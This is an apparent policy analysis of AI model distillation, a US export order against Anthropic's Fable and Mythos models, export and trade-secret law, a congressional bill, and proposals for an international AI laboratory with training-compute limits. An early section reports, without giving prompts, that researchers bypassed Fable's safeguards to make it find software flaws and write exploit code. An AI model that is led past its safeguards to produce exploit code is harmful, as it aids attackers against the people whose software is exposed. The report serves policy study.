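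Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. On 30 June only a set of American organisations had it, and Anthropic was still talking to the government about the foreign Glasswing partners.

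### What the order was meant to stop

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The reported worry was therefore that the wrong people could use Fable as if it were Mythos, not that someone could train another model on Fable's answers.

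Cutting off access works better against a criminal who needs Fable to find flaws than against a developer who has already saved its answers.

Anthropic denied that the bypass gave anyone much help. When it repeated the Amazon test, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. The eight included Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses partly by how much they add to what a user can do with existing tools. That criterion is close to the test for a capability leak, and on Anthropic's results the Amazon bypass would score near zero on it.

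Anthropic was not a neutral judge of whether its product should be on sale, though. It called the flaws minor and already known, but the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of press reports describes a bypass that unlocked Fable's full cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws. The government could have settled the matter by publishing its reasons, but Lutnick gave none in his letter.

### Weights, access and outputs in export law

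Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national had no precedent.

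Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a power to control items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some basis for concern about that risk, but finds no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for a user in a country such as Canada.

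Whether the order was lawful depends largely on what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses Claude. The export could be the weights, access to the model, or the individual answers.

Weights are the easiest case because a company that sends them abroad has exported the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a foreign employee access to them would probably count as an export too. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule to control the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

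Customers of Fable only use the model remotely, and Commerce had long treated remote use as a service. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have it.

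An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers how Commerce might use distillation to defend the order. Commerce could argue that if a customer can rebuild much of a model from its answers, then giving access amounts to releasing the technology. In response, the essay compares models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, yet under the export rules, showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

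The reply underrates how quickly distillation can work. Reverse engineering a large program is slow, but a thousand well-chosen answers have been enough to improve a student model greatly. The essay's conclusion still seems right, though for a reason the essay doesn't give. The test under the export rules is whether a release reveals the technology, and distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing its design.

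Export law can apply separately to a model's answers, because it can cover information regardless of who or what wrote it. In December 2025, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argued that a detailed design for a missile guidance system is controlled technical data even if a chatbot produced it. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, had tested models from four American developers with the help of an expert on the arms export rules. The testers did not try to bypass safeguards, yet every model produced information that the rules would probably cover in at least one category of weapon. They did not build anything to check whether the information was correct.

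According to Just Security's analysis, the company that runs the model is probably the exporter, and it can face civil penalties even if it didn't mean to export anything. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the answer can depend on who receives it. For example, a company might need no licence to send a document to a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden to send it to a Russian in Russia. But a model has to answer in seconds, and the company can't be sure where the user is. Refusing every question that touches on aerospace or advanced manufacturing would avoid the risk but make the model useless to many honest engineers.

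Controls on the content of answers would also do little against distillation, since nobody would classify worked solutions to mathematics problems as military technology. The June order covered such answers because it covered all use of the two models, including harmless uses such as cooking advice.

The order soon drew legal and constitutional objections. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, claiming that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later. The digital-rights group EFF compares restrictions on AI models to the 1990s controls on encryption software, which EFF challenged in a court case that helped establish that computer code is protected speech.

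### Is distillation illegal?

No American law clearly forbids a company from training its model on the outputs of another company's model. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, reviews the available laws and finds each inadequate.

Anthropic has no copyright in an answer that Claude wrote by itself, because a federal appeals court held in 2025 that only a human can be an author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

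Trade secret law looks more promising because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret. But a distiller never sees the weights, and anyone with an account can get the answers it collects. Also, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal law on the subject, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. Misrepresentation is improper under the Act, so a distiller who opens accounts under false names is in a weaker position than one who uses its real name.

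The best precedent for AI companies is *Compulife v. Newman*, a life insurance case in which the defendants used automated requests to take 43 million quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a quote, but the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that collecting it by machine could be improper. The comparison with Claude is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, so a competitor who took enough of them had a copy of part of it. Claude composes each answer on request, and someone who collects a million answers still has no copy of any part of the model.

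Contract is the most direct route. The large AI companies' terms of service forbid customers to use answers to train competing models, so a customer who does this breaks a contract. Tiwari objects that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Anthropic says SenseTime bought saved Claude conversations from data vendors, so SenseTime may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, may also apply. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act, but creating false accounts after the supplier has closed the real ones might be.

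*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), published by the Institute for Law and AI, concludes from much the same review that governments should target illegitimate access rather than distillation itself. Sokhansanj argues that companies should be free to share information about fraudulent accounts and that prosecutors should pursue people who evade bans. He opposes giving AI companies a property right in their models' answers because they trained those models on other people's writing and because the right would help a few large firms keep out competitors. Distillation is also common among American developers. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

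The policy is sensible, though limited, and it avoids having to prove which answers went into which model. But later reports from Anthropic have weakened some of the evidence behind it. Sokhansanj argued in July that DeepSeek was among China's best developers despite only 150,000 exchanges with Claude, which suggested that distillation mattered little. In September, Anthropic reported 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks. Sokhansanj also saw no evidence that distillers were getting hidden reasoning, which would have strengthened a trade-secret claim. In October, Anthropic said it had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which implies that some had been getting hidden reasoning.

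His approach has more difficulty with the trade in saved conversations, because the conversations can come from legitimate accounts (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283), targets distillation by foreign companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April, a week after its introduction, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

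Under the proposal described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish their names. Commerce officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed organisations. The president could also choose to freeze the companies' American assets.

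The investigation might be worth more than the penalties because it would have to examine how much distillation contributes to each company's models, which outsiders can't currently measure. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million through 2031, which seems cheap if the findings are reliable.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the bill but thinks it defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. An AI company could then widen the meaning of an "attack" by rewriting its own terms.

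The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, but the model-theft bill was not among them.

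Two other proposals are closer to what Sokhansanj recommends. One would let AI companies share more information about distillation and other threats, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The other, introduced in October, would have a federal standards agency work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

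### What the chosen partners gained

By early June, Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Much of the benefit could reach people who never used the model, because fixing a flaw in a popular program protects everyone who installs the update. That includes users in countries with no Glasswing partner.

However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching have become the bottleneck. It did not say how many flaws partners had fixed. A published fix can also show attackers where the old flaw was, which puts a hospital that updates its systems once a year at risk.

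Outsiders also can't choose what the partners examine. A water company's control software may have many flaws that Mythos could find, but the company gets nothing from the scheme if it isn't a partner and no partner uses the same software. People who receive only finished proofs or protein structures likewise can't choose which ones are produced.

If Anthropic closed the partners' accounts, they could keep their repaired software but couldn't use Mythos to examine new code. Most of what they received is therefore benefit and not leaked capability. The June shutdown is a poor test of this claim because the two models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models, presumably including Mythos Preview, kept working. Axios nevertheless reports that the loss of the two models set back the cyber capabilities of American allies.

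### Whether the capability stayed contained

Nobody appears to have accused a Glasswing partner of distilling Mythos, though the partners had the means. At $125 per million tokens, their $100 million of free usage would buy 800 billion tokens of answers, about twice the earlier estimate for all the Chinese campaigns in Anthropic's September report. In practice, a large share must have gone on feeding in code for the model to read. The partners also include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all develop AI models. Anthropic relied on contracts and on knowing who its customers were, since it could hardly limit the number of answers without hampering the search for flaws.

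Restricting access to Mythos did not protect the same model when Anthropic sold it as Fable. American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5. If so, a good deal of capability may have leaked through the public version. Fable's safeguards would have kept most hacking answers out of that data, but Anthropic says that a student model can pick up cyber skills from exchanges that barely mention cybersecurity.

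Restricting access by nationality does especially little to prevent distillation. An American with a valid account can save the model's answers and sell them abroad, while the June order shut out a Canadian engineer repairing software for an American hospital. Glasswing vets organisations one at a time, which at least takes into account what they intend to do with the model.

Even perfect containment would not have worked for long, because other developers were catching up independently. In June Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. By November its own ordinary models had overtaken Mythos 5.1, an early successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. It lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at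 61%, but the two companies' models faced different tasks, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

### What exclusion cost

The June order made Fable unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks because of a bypass that, according to Anthropic, revealed nothing new. To get Fable back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The lasting drawback is that it also blocks harmless requests in everyday programming more often than before. Fable sends blocked requests to a weaker model, so these customers still get an answer, though from a model they didn't choose.

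Access to Mythos has since widened. Security teams and life scientists can apply through verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. An organisation that Anthropic turns down, or that lacks the staff to apply, still has to use Fable, with its filters.

Foreign governments have more reason to worry than most customers. Anthropic had just invited organisations in more than 15 countries to depend on its models for their defence when Washington cut off the newest version without notice, and American organisations were the first to get it back. Sokhansanj's approach would not have helped the foreign organisations, since their access was legitimate. The episode gives mid-sized countries an argument for building models together. A country that fears losing its uranium supply can store fuel for several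 years, but it can't store a model's answers to questions that haven't come up yet. The nearest thing to a reserve is an open-weight model on its own computers, which would keep working whatever the Commerce Department decided but might find fewer flaws.

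## Proposals for a single international laboratory that shares benefits

When the June order took Fable off the market, its customers could still buy GPT or Gemini. Some proposals would replace these competing suppliers, at least for the most advanced AI, with one international laboratory or project that shares the benefits. They differ in what members would receive, and several have no rule about training other models on the laboratory's outputs.

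### What each proposal offers

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the strictest of these proposals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly a system that can do almost any mental work a person can. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that nobody outside MAGIC should use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Members would first receive finished scientific results, similar to AlphaFold's protein structures, because these cost almost nothing to share with another country. They would receive general-purpose systems later if MAGIC could make them safe. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes the same institution, specifies closed-off facilities and an isolated network. That would suit the first stage, since nobody outside could send the model a question.

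Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss training other models on MAGIC's outputs. The closest they come is saying that scientific results "would have to be verified to pose no safety risks" before release. They are more careful with MAGIC's research, which they want vetted even before researchers from member countries see it. They point out that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model might also make the largest existing models much more capable. They therefore restrict the methods but treat the results as safe to share after a check. This is nearly right for protein structures, because MAGIC would not restrict narrow systems and a member could legally train its own protein model anyway, but it no longer holds once members can query a general-purpose system.

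Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative that would offer fairly priced access to advanced AI, along with education and infrastructure, and could make access a reward for joining a safety agreement. They warn in a footnote that "it may be difficult to protect broadly-deployed models from imitation". In a separate proposal for a joint safety project, they note that researchers might "clone the model via access to its outputs", and suggest restricting membership and what each researcher can see. Those precautions could work for a few hundred scientists, but the Collaborative would serve whole populations. It is also partly meant to allow the deeper access that companies withhold, so without new safeguards it might leak more capability than the companies do.

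Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its proposal on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 and which ran a global satellite communications system. Members invested capital and paid for what they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, and "free access to all inventions, technical data and information".

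Intelsat shared technical data, but it could decide about that separately from providing service, because making a telephone call by satellite taught the caller nothing about building satellites. An AI laboratory could keep all its technical data secret and still pass on capability through its models' answers. Domestic and regional systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and 1980s, though Forethought's history doesn't establish whether the shared data helped them. For AGI, Forethought suggests giving a few founding members full technological access and everyone else less. It leaves open how to restrict "the proliferation of dangerous capabilities" while spreading beneficial ones.

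A second paper, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty. Members would receive profits and votes, and could buy advanced chips. Non-members that followed the rules would get a smaller share of the profits and "cheap restricted API access". The paper doesn't explain the restrictions, and the treaty has no clause against training on the model's answers. A model could meet the treaty's definition of secure even if customers saved its answers, because the definition requires only that nobody can steal the model, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically alter it into an unsafe one.

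*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer, and "non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities", rather than relying on a single laboratory. It restricts abilities according to whether they are dangerous, whereas the uranium model lets countries use a technology without making it themselves. A poor country that distilled a good medical adviser from another model's answers would arguably be a success by this standard. But dangerous abilities are hard to separate from harmless ones if Anthropic is right that a student model can gain biological or cyber skills from exchanges that barely mention either subject.

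### Limits on training compute

A treaty might not need to protect the laboratory's outputs if nobody had the computing power to train on them. A country with those outputs but no permitted compute would be in a similar position to a country with reactor fuel but no centrifuges to enrich it further.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose detailed limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence instead of founding a laboratory, but the same limits could support either plan. The draft counts the arithmetic operations in each training run:

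- above 10²², the developer must report the run in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and get American and Chinese approval;
- above 10²³, nobody may carry out further training on a model that existed before the treaty;
- above 10²⁴, nobody may carry out the run at all, apart from special exemptions.

Below 10²², developers need no approval and face no oversight.

Suppose a country wants to train an existing open-weight model with 32 billion weights on 800,000 of the laboratory's answers, about as many samples as DeepSeek used. If the answers average 8,000 tokens, they contain 6.4 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, one pass over them takes

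6 × 32 billion × 6.4 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

That is about an eighth of the lowest threshold, so the country could make eight passes without telling anyone. The hardware would be legal too, because the draft requires declared, monitored facilities only for clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their top speed, they would finish one pass in a little over two days.

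The same arithmetic shows which kinds of training the draft would restrict.

| Training run for a model with 32 billion weights | Operations | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 1,000 answers | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | No oversight |
| One pass over 800,000 answers | 1.2 × 10²¹ | No oversight |
| Reinforcement learning with 5 million attempts | About 10²² | Borderline |
| One pass over 380 billion tokens of answers | 7.3 × 10²² | Needs approval |
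| New base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

The reinforcement learning run is about the size of DeepSeek's, again assuming 8,000 tokens per attempt, and includes generating the attempts. The 380 billion tokens are the earlier rough estimate for all the campaigns in Anthropic's September report.

The limits would prevent new base models of this kind but still allow most distillation, and a country that already has base models doesn't need a new one. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. They accept that a treaty can't stop people using weights that developers have already published, but think it can prevent large modifications to those weights.

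Distillation adds very little computing to the open-weight model it starts from. If that model took 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, its training accounts for more than 99.9% of the computing used to produce the finished student. By comparison, enriching uranium to reactor grade takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The country in this example has its fuel and a legal, uninspected set of centrifuges.

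The draft also counts a cluster's memory, and this rule might be more of an obstacle. 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, and ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, so an undeclared cluster could train a model with at most about 80 billion weights this way. That is enough for the student in the example, which needs about 512 gigabytes, but not for R1, which has 671 billion weights. R1 might just fit if a developer left its weights unchanged and trained a small addition to them, as LoRA does.

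Compute limits would also have the unwanted side effect of making the laboratory's answers more useful to a distiller than they are today. The size of a capability leak depends on the recipient's other ways to gain the capability, and the limits close off most of them. Without a treaty, a country might train its own base model or spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Under the treaty, it couldn't train the base model at all and would need permission for a large reinforcement learning run, but modest distillation would remain legal.

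Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. To catch the run with 800,000 answers, the limit would have to be around 10²¹ operations, which 16 H100s can reach in less than a day at top speed. Inspectors would then have to approve a lot of ordinary university research. Training on a thousand answers, the number Muennighoff and colleagues used, would take about four minutes per pass on the same chips, and inspectors couldn't supervise every run of that size.

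For larger runs, the draft lets inspectors examine the training data and restricts developers to an approved list of methods. The list could exclude training on the laboratory's outputs, which would at least make it difficult to carry out a very large distillation run openly.

The remaining runs would matter more if the teacher model kept improving. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would also halt the development of better teachers, so imitation alone could not bring open-weight models much beyond today's best models. MAGIC would keep building better teachers, which would give distillers new capabilities to copy, but they would have to train those capabilities into increasingly old base models.

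Forethought's draft treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the threshold in the other two plans. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A country could therefore use about 250 times as much computing as R1 required before needing the project's approval, so this limit would not hinder distillation or even the training of a good base model.

### One supplier instead of several

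If compute limits can't stop distillation, the laboratory has to protect its outputs, which would be easier for a sole supplier. A distiller banned by Anthropic can try another company, as Zhipu did after running into Fable's safeguards, but a sole laboratory would have no competitors with weaker defences. It would also see all the traffic, so it wouldn't need to share information with other companies, which antitrust law might not allow.

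Closing an account would also be a much heavier penalty. A member country caught distilling could lose access for its hospitals and ministries as well as its AI developers. The penalty might be too heavy to use, because patients would suffer for what a defence ministry had done.

Member governments could vouch for every user, which would make fraudulent accounts much harder to open than they are at Anthropic. But a government is also a likely distiller, and it wouldn't need fraudulent accounts. If a million office workers in a small country each received ten answers a day, the 800,000 answers in the example would be less than a tenth of one day's total. By saving its employees' conversations, the government could accumulate a training set without anyone sending a suspicious request.

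Those answers would be about everyday office work, and nobody would have checked them, so they would be poorer training data than DeepSeek's selected samples. A treaty could still forbid governments from training on them, but inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they count fuel assemblies.

A sole supplier could also refuse to help with AI development. If a company did this today, programmers would switch to its competitors' models. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and leaves work such as drug discovery and climate modelling unrestricted. The draft applies this rule to researchers, but a laboratory could apply it to its model's answers.

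Such a rule would cut off the more obvious kinds of engineering help that Chinese developers got from Claude. It would also block some honest scientists, because a climate modeller and an AI developer can ask the same question about making a calculation run faster. Both could still get help from open-weight programming models.

The laboratory would also be free to offer narrow tools. Competition pushes companies towards general-purpose assistants, but a laboratory funded by its members could offer one tool that reads X-rays and another that forecasts floods, each returning a single type of result. A model trained on the X-ray tool's outputs would learn to read X-rays, and MAGIC would allow a member to build such a model anyway. Narrow tools would meet only part of the demand. A tax office that wants help with letters needs a model with good general language skills, and the letters that model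 produces would be useful for training another one.

These advantages and the dangers both arise because customers have no other supplier. Forethought lists abuse of concentrated power and reduced innovation among the drawbacks of a centralised project. Mistakes would also be harder to escape. If a government issued an order like June's against a sole supplier, every member could lose its most advanced AI.

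### Countries that can use AI but not make it

A laboratory that succeeded in sharing benefits but not capability would leave its members dependent on it. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey illustrate the risk of such dependence with the June order, which cut European organisations off from Mythos. They argue that mid-sized economies must either rely on foreign models and risk losing the service or its best features, or use less AI and fall behind.

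Reliable access would solve only part of this problem, because members would still have no say in how the developer trains and tests its models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the related complaint that "a narrow few" increasingly decide who gets access, and that they treat the decision as a matter of national security.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to build advanced models together, with each partner guaranteed access to the result and a voice in its training. This would satisfy the wish for technological self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues list among the motives for benefit sharing. Leaks between partners wouldn't be a problem, since the partnership would exist to give them the capability. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case, citing the physics laboratory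 CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

The partnership's obvious weakness is computing power. The *Blueprint* estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has roughly a tenth as much as the United States, and expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. New techniques let data centres in different countries train one model together, but nobody has demonstrated the most attractive of these at the scale of the largest models. A partnership would also have to buy its chips from an outside supplier. This would leave it less dependent than relying on an API would, because installed chips keep working after the supplier stops selling them, while API access can be cut off the same day.

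A more basic difficulty is that joint development conflicts with the stricter treaties. Both MAGIC and the MIRI draft set the limit at 10²⁴ operations, which is less than R1 needed. A European partnership that tried to build a competitive model would be doing what those agreements prohibit. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will consider the restriction worthwhile, but supporters of a single laboratory then have to offer the other countries some protection.

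The laboratory could guarantee supply to its members, but they can't stockpile answers as they can fuel, so the guarantee has to cover the model itself. Under Forethought's plan, half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other eight founding countries. All nine would hold pieces of the encrypted weights, if this proves technically feasible, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. Six of the other eight could therefore unlock it without American consent and run it on their own territory.

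That is a serious guarantee for Germany or Japan if they can find five allies. Sweden and Kenya, which are not founders, would have only the treaty's promises.

The other main reply is to give countries ownership shares. Forethought would reserve 10% of the project for countries that follow the rules, dividing half of it equally and half by population. If 190 countries took part, Sweden would own about 0.03%. On annual profits of $1 trillion, it would receive around $330 million, or about $30 per person. It would not get a seat on the board, which is open only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Sweden could buy more shares and become a voting member, but the United States would start with 52% and could decide most questions alone.

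Intelsat's history gives some hope that such terms can improve. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped its share at 40%. Forethought explains that European governments had accepted the first terms, with a promise of later negotiations, because everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink in the meantime. Forethought's draft treaty copies this arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the Europeans were free to develop their own satellite technology, and Intelsat gave them its technical data. Countries that had agreed not to build advanced AI, and had received only its outputs, would probably be in a weaker position when negotiations resumed.
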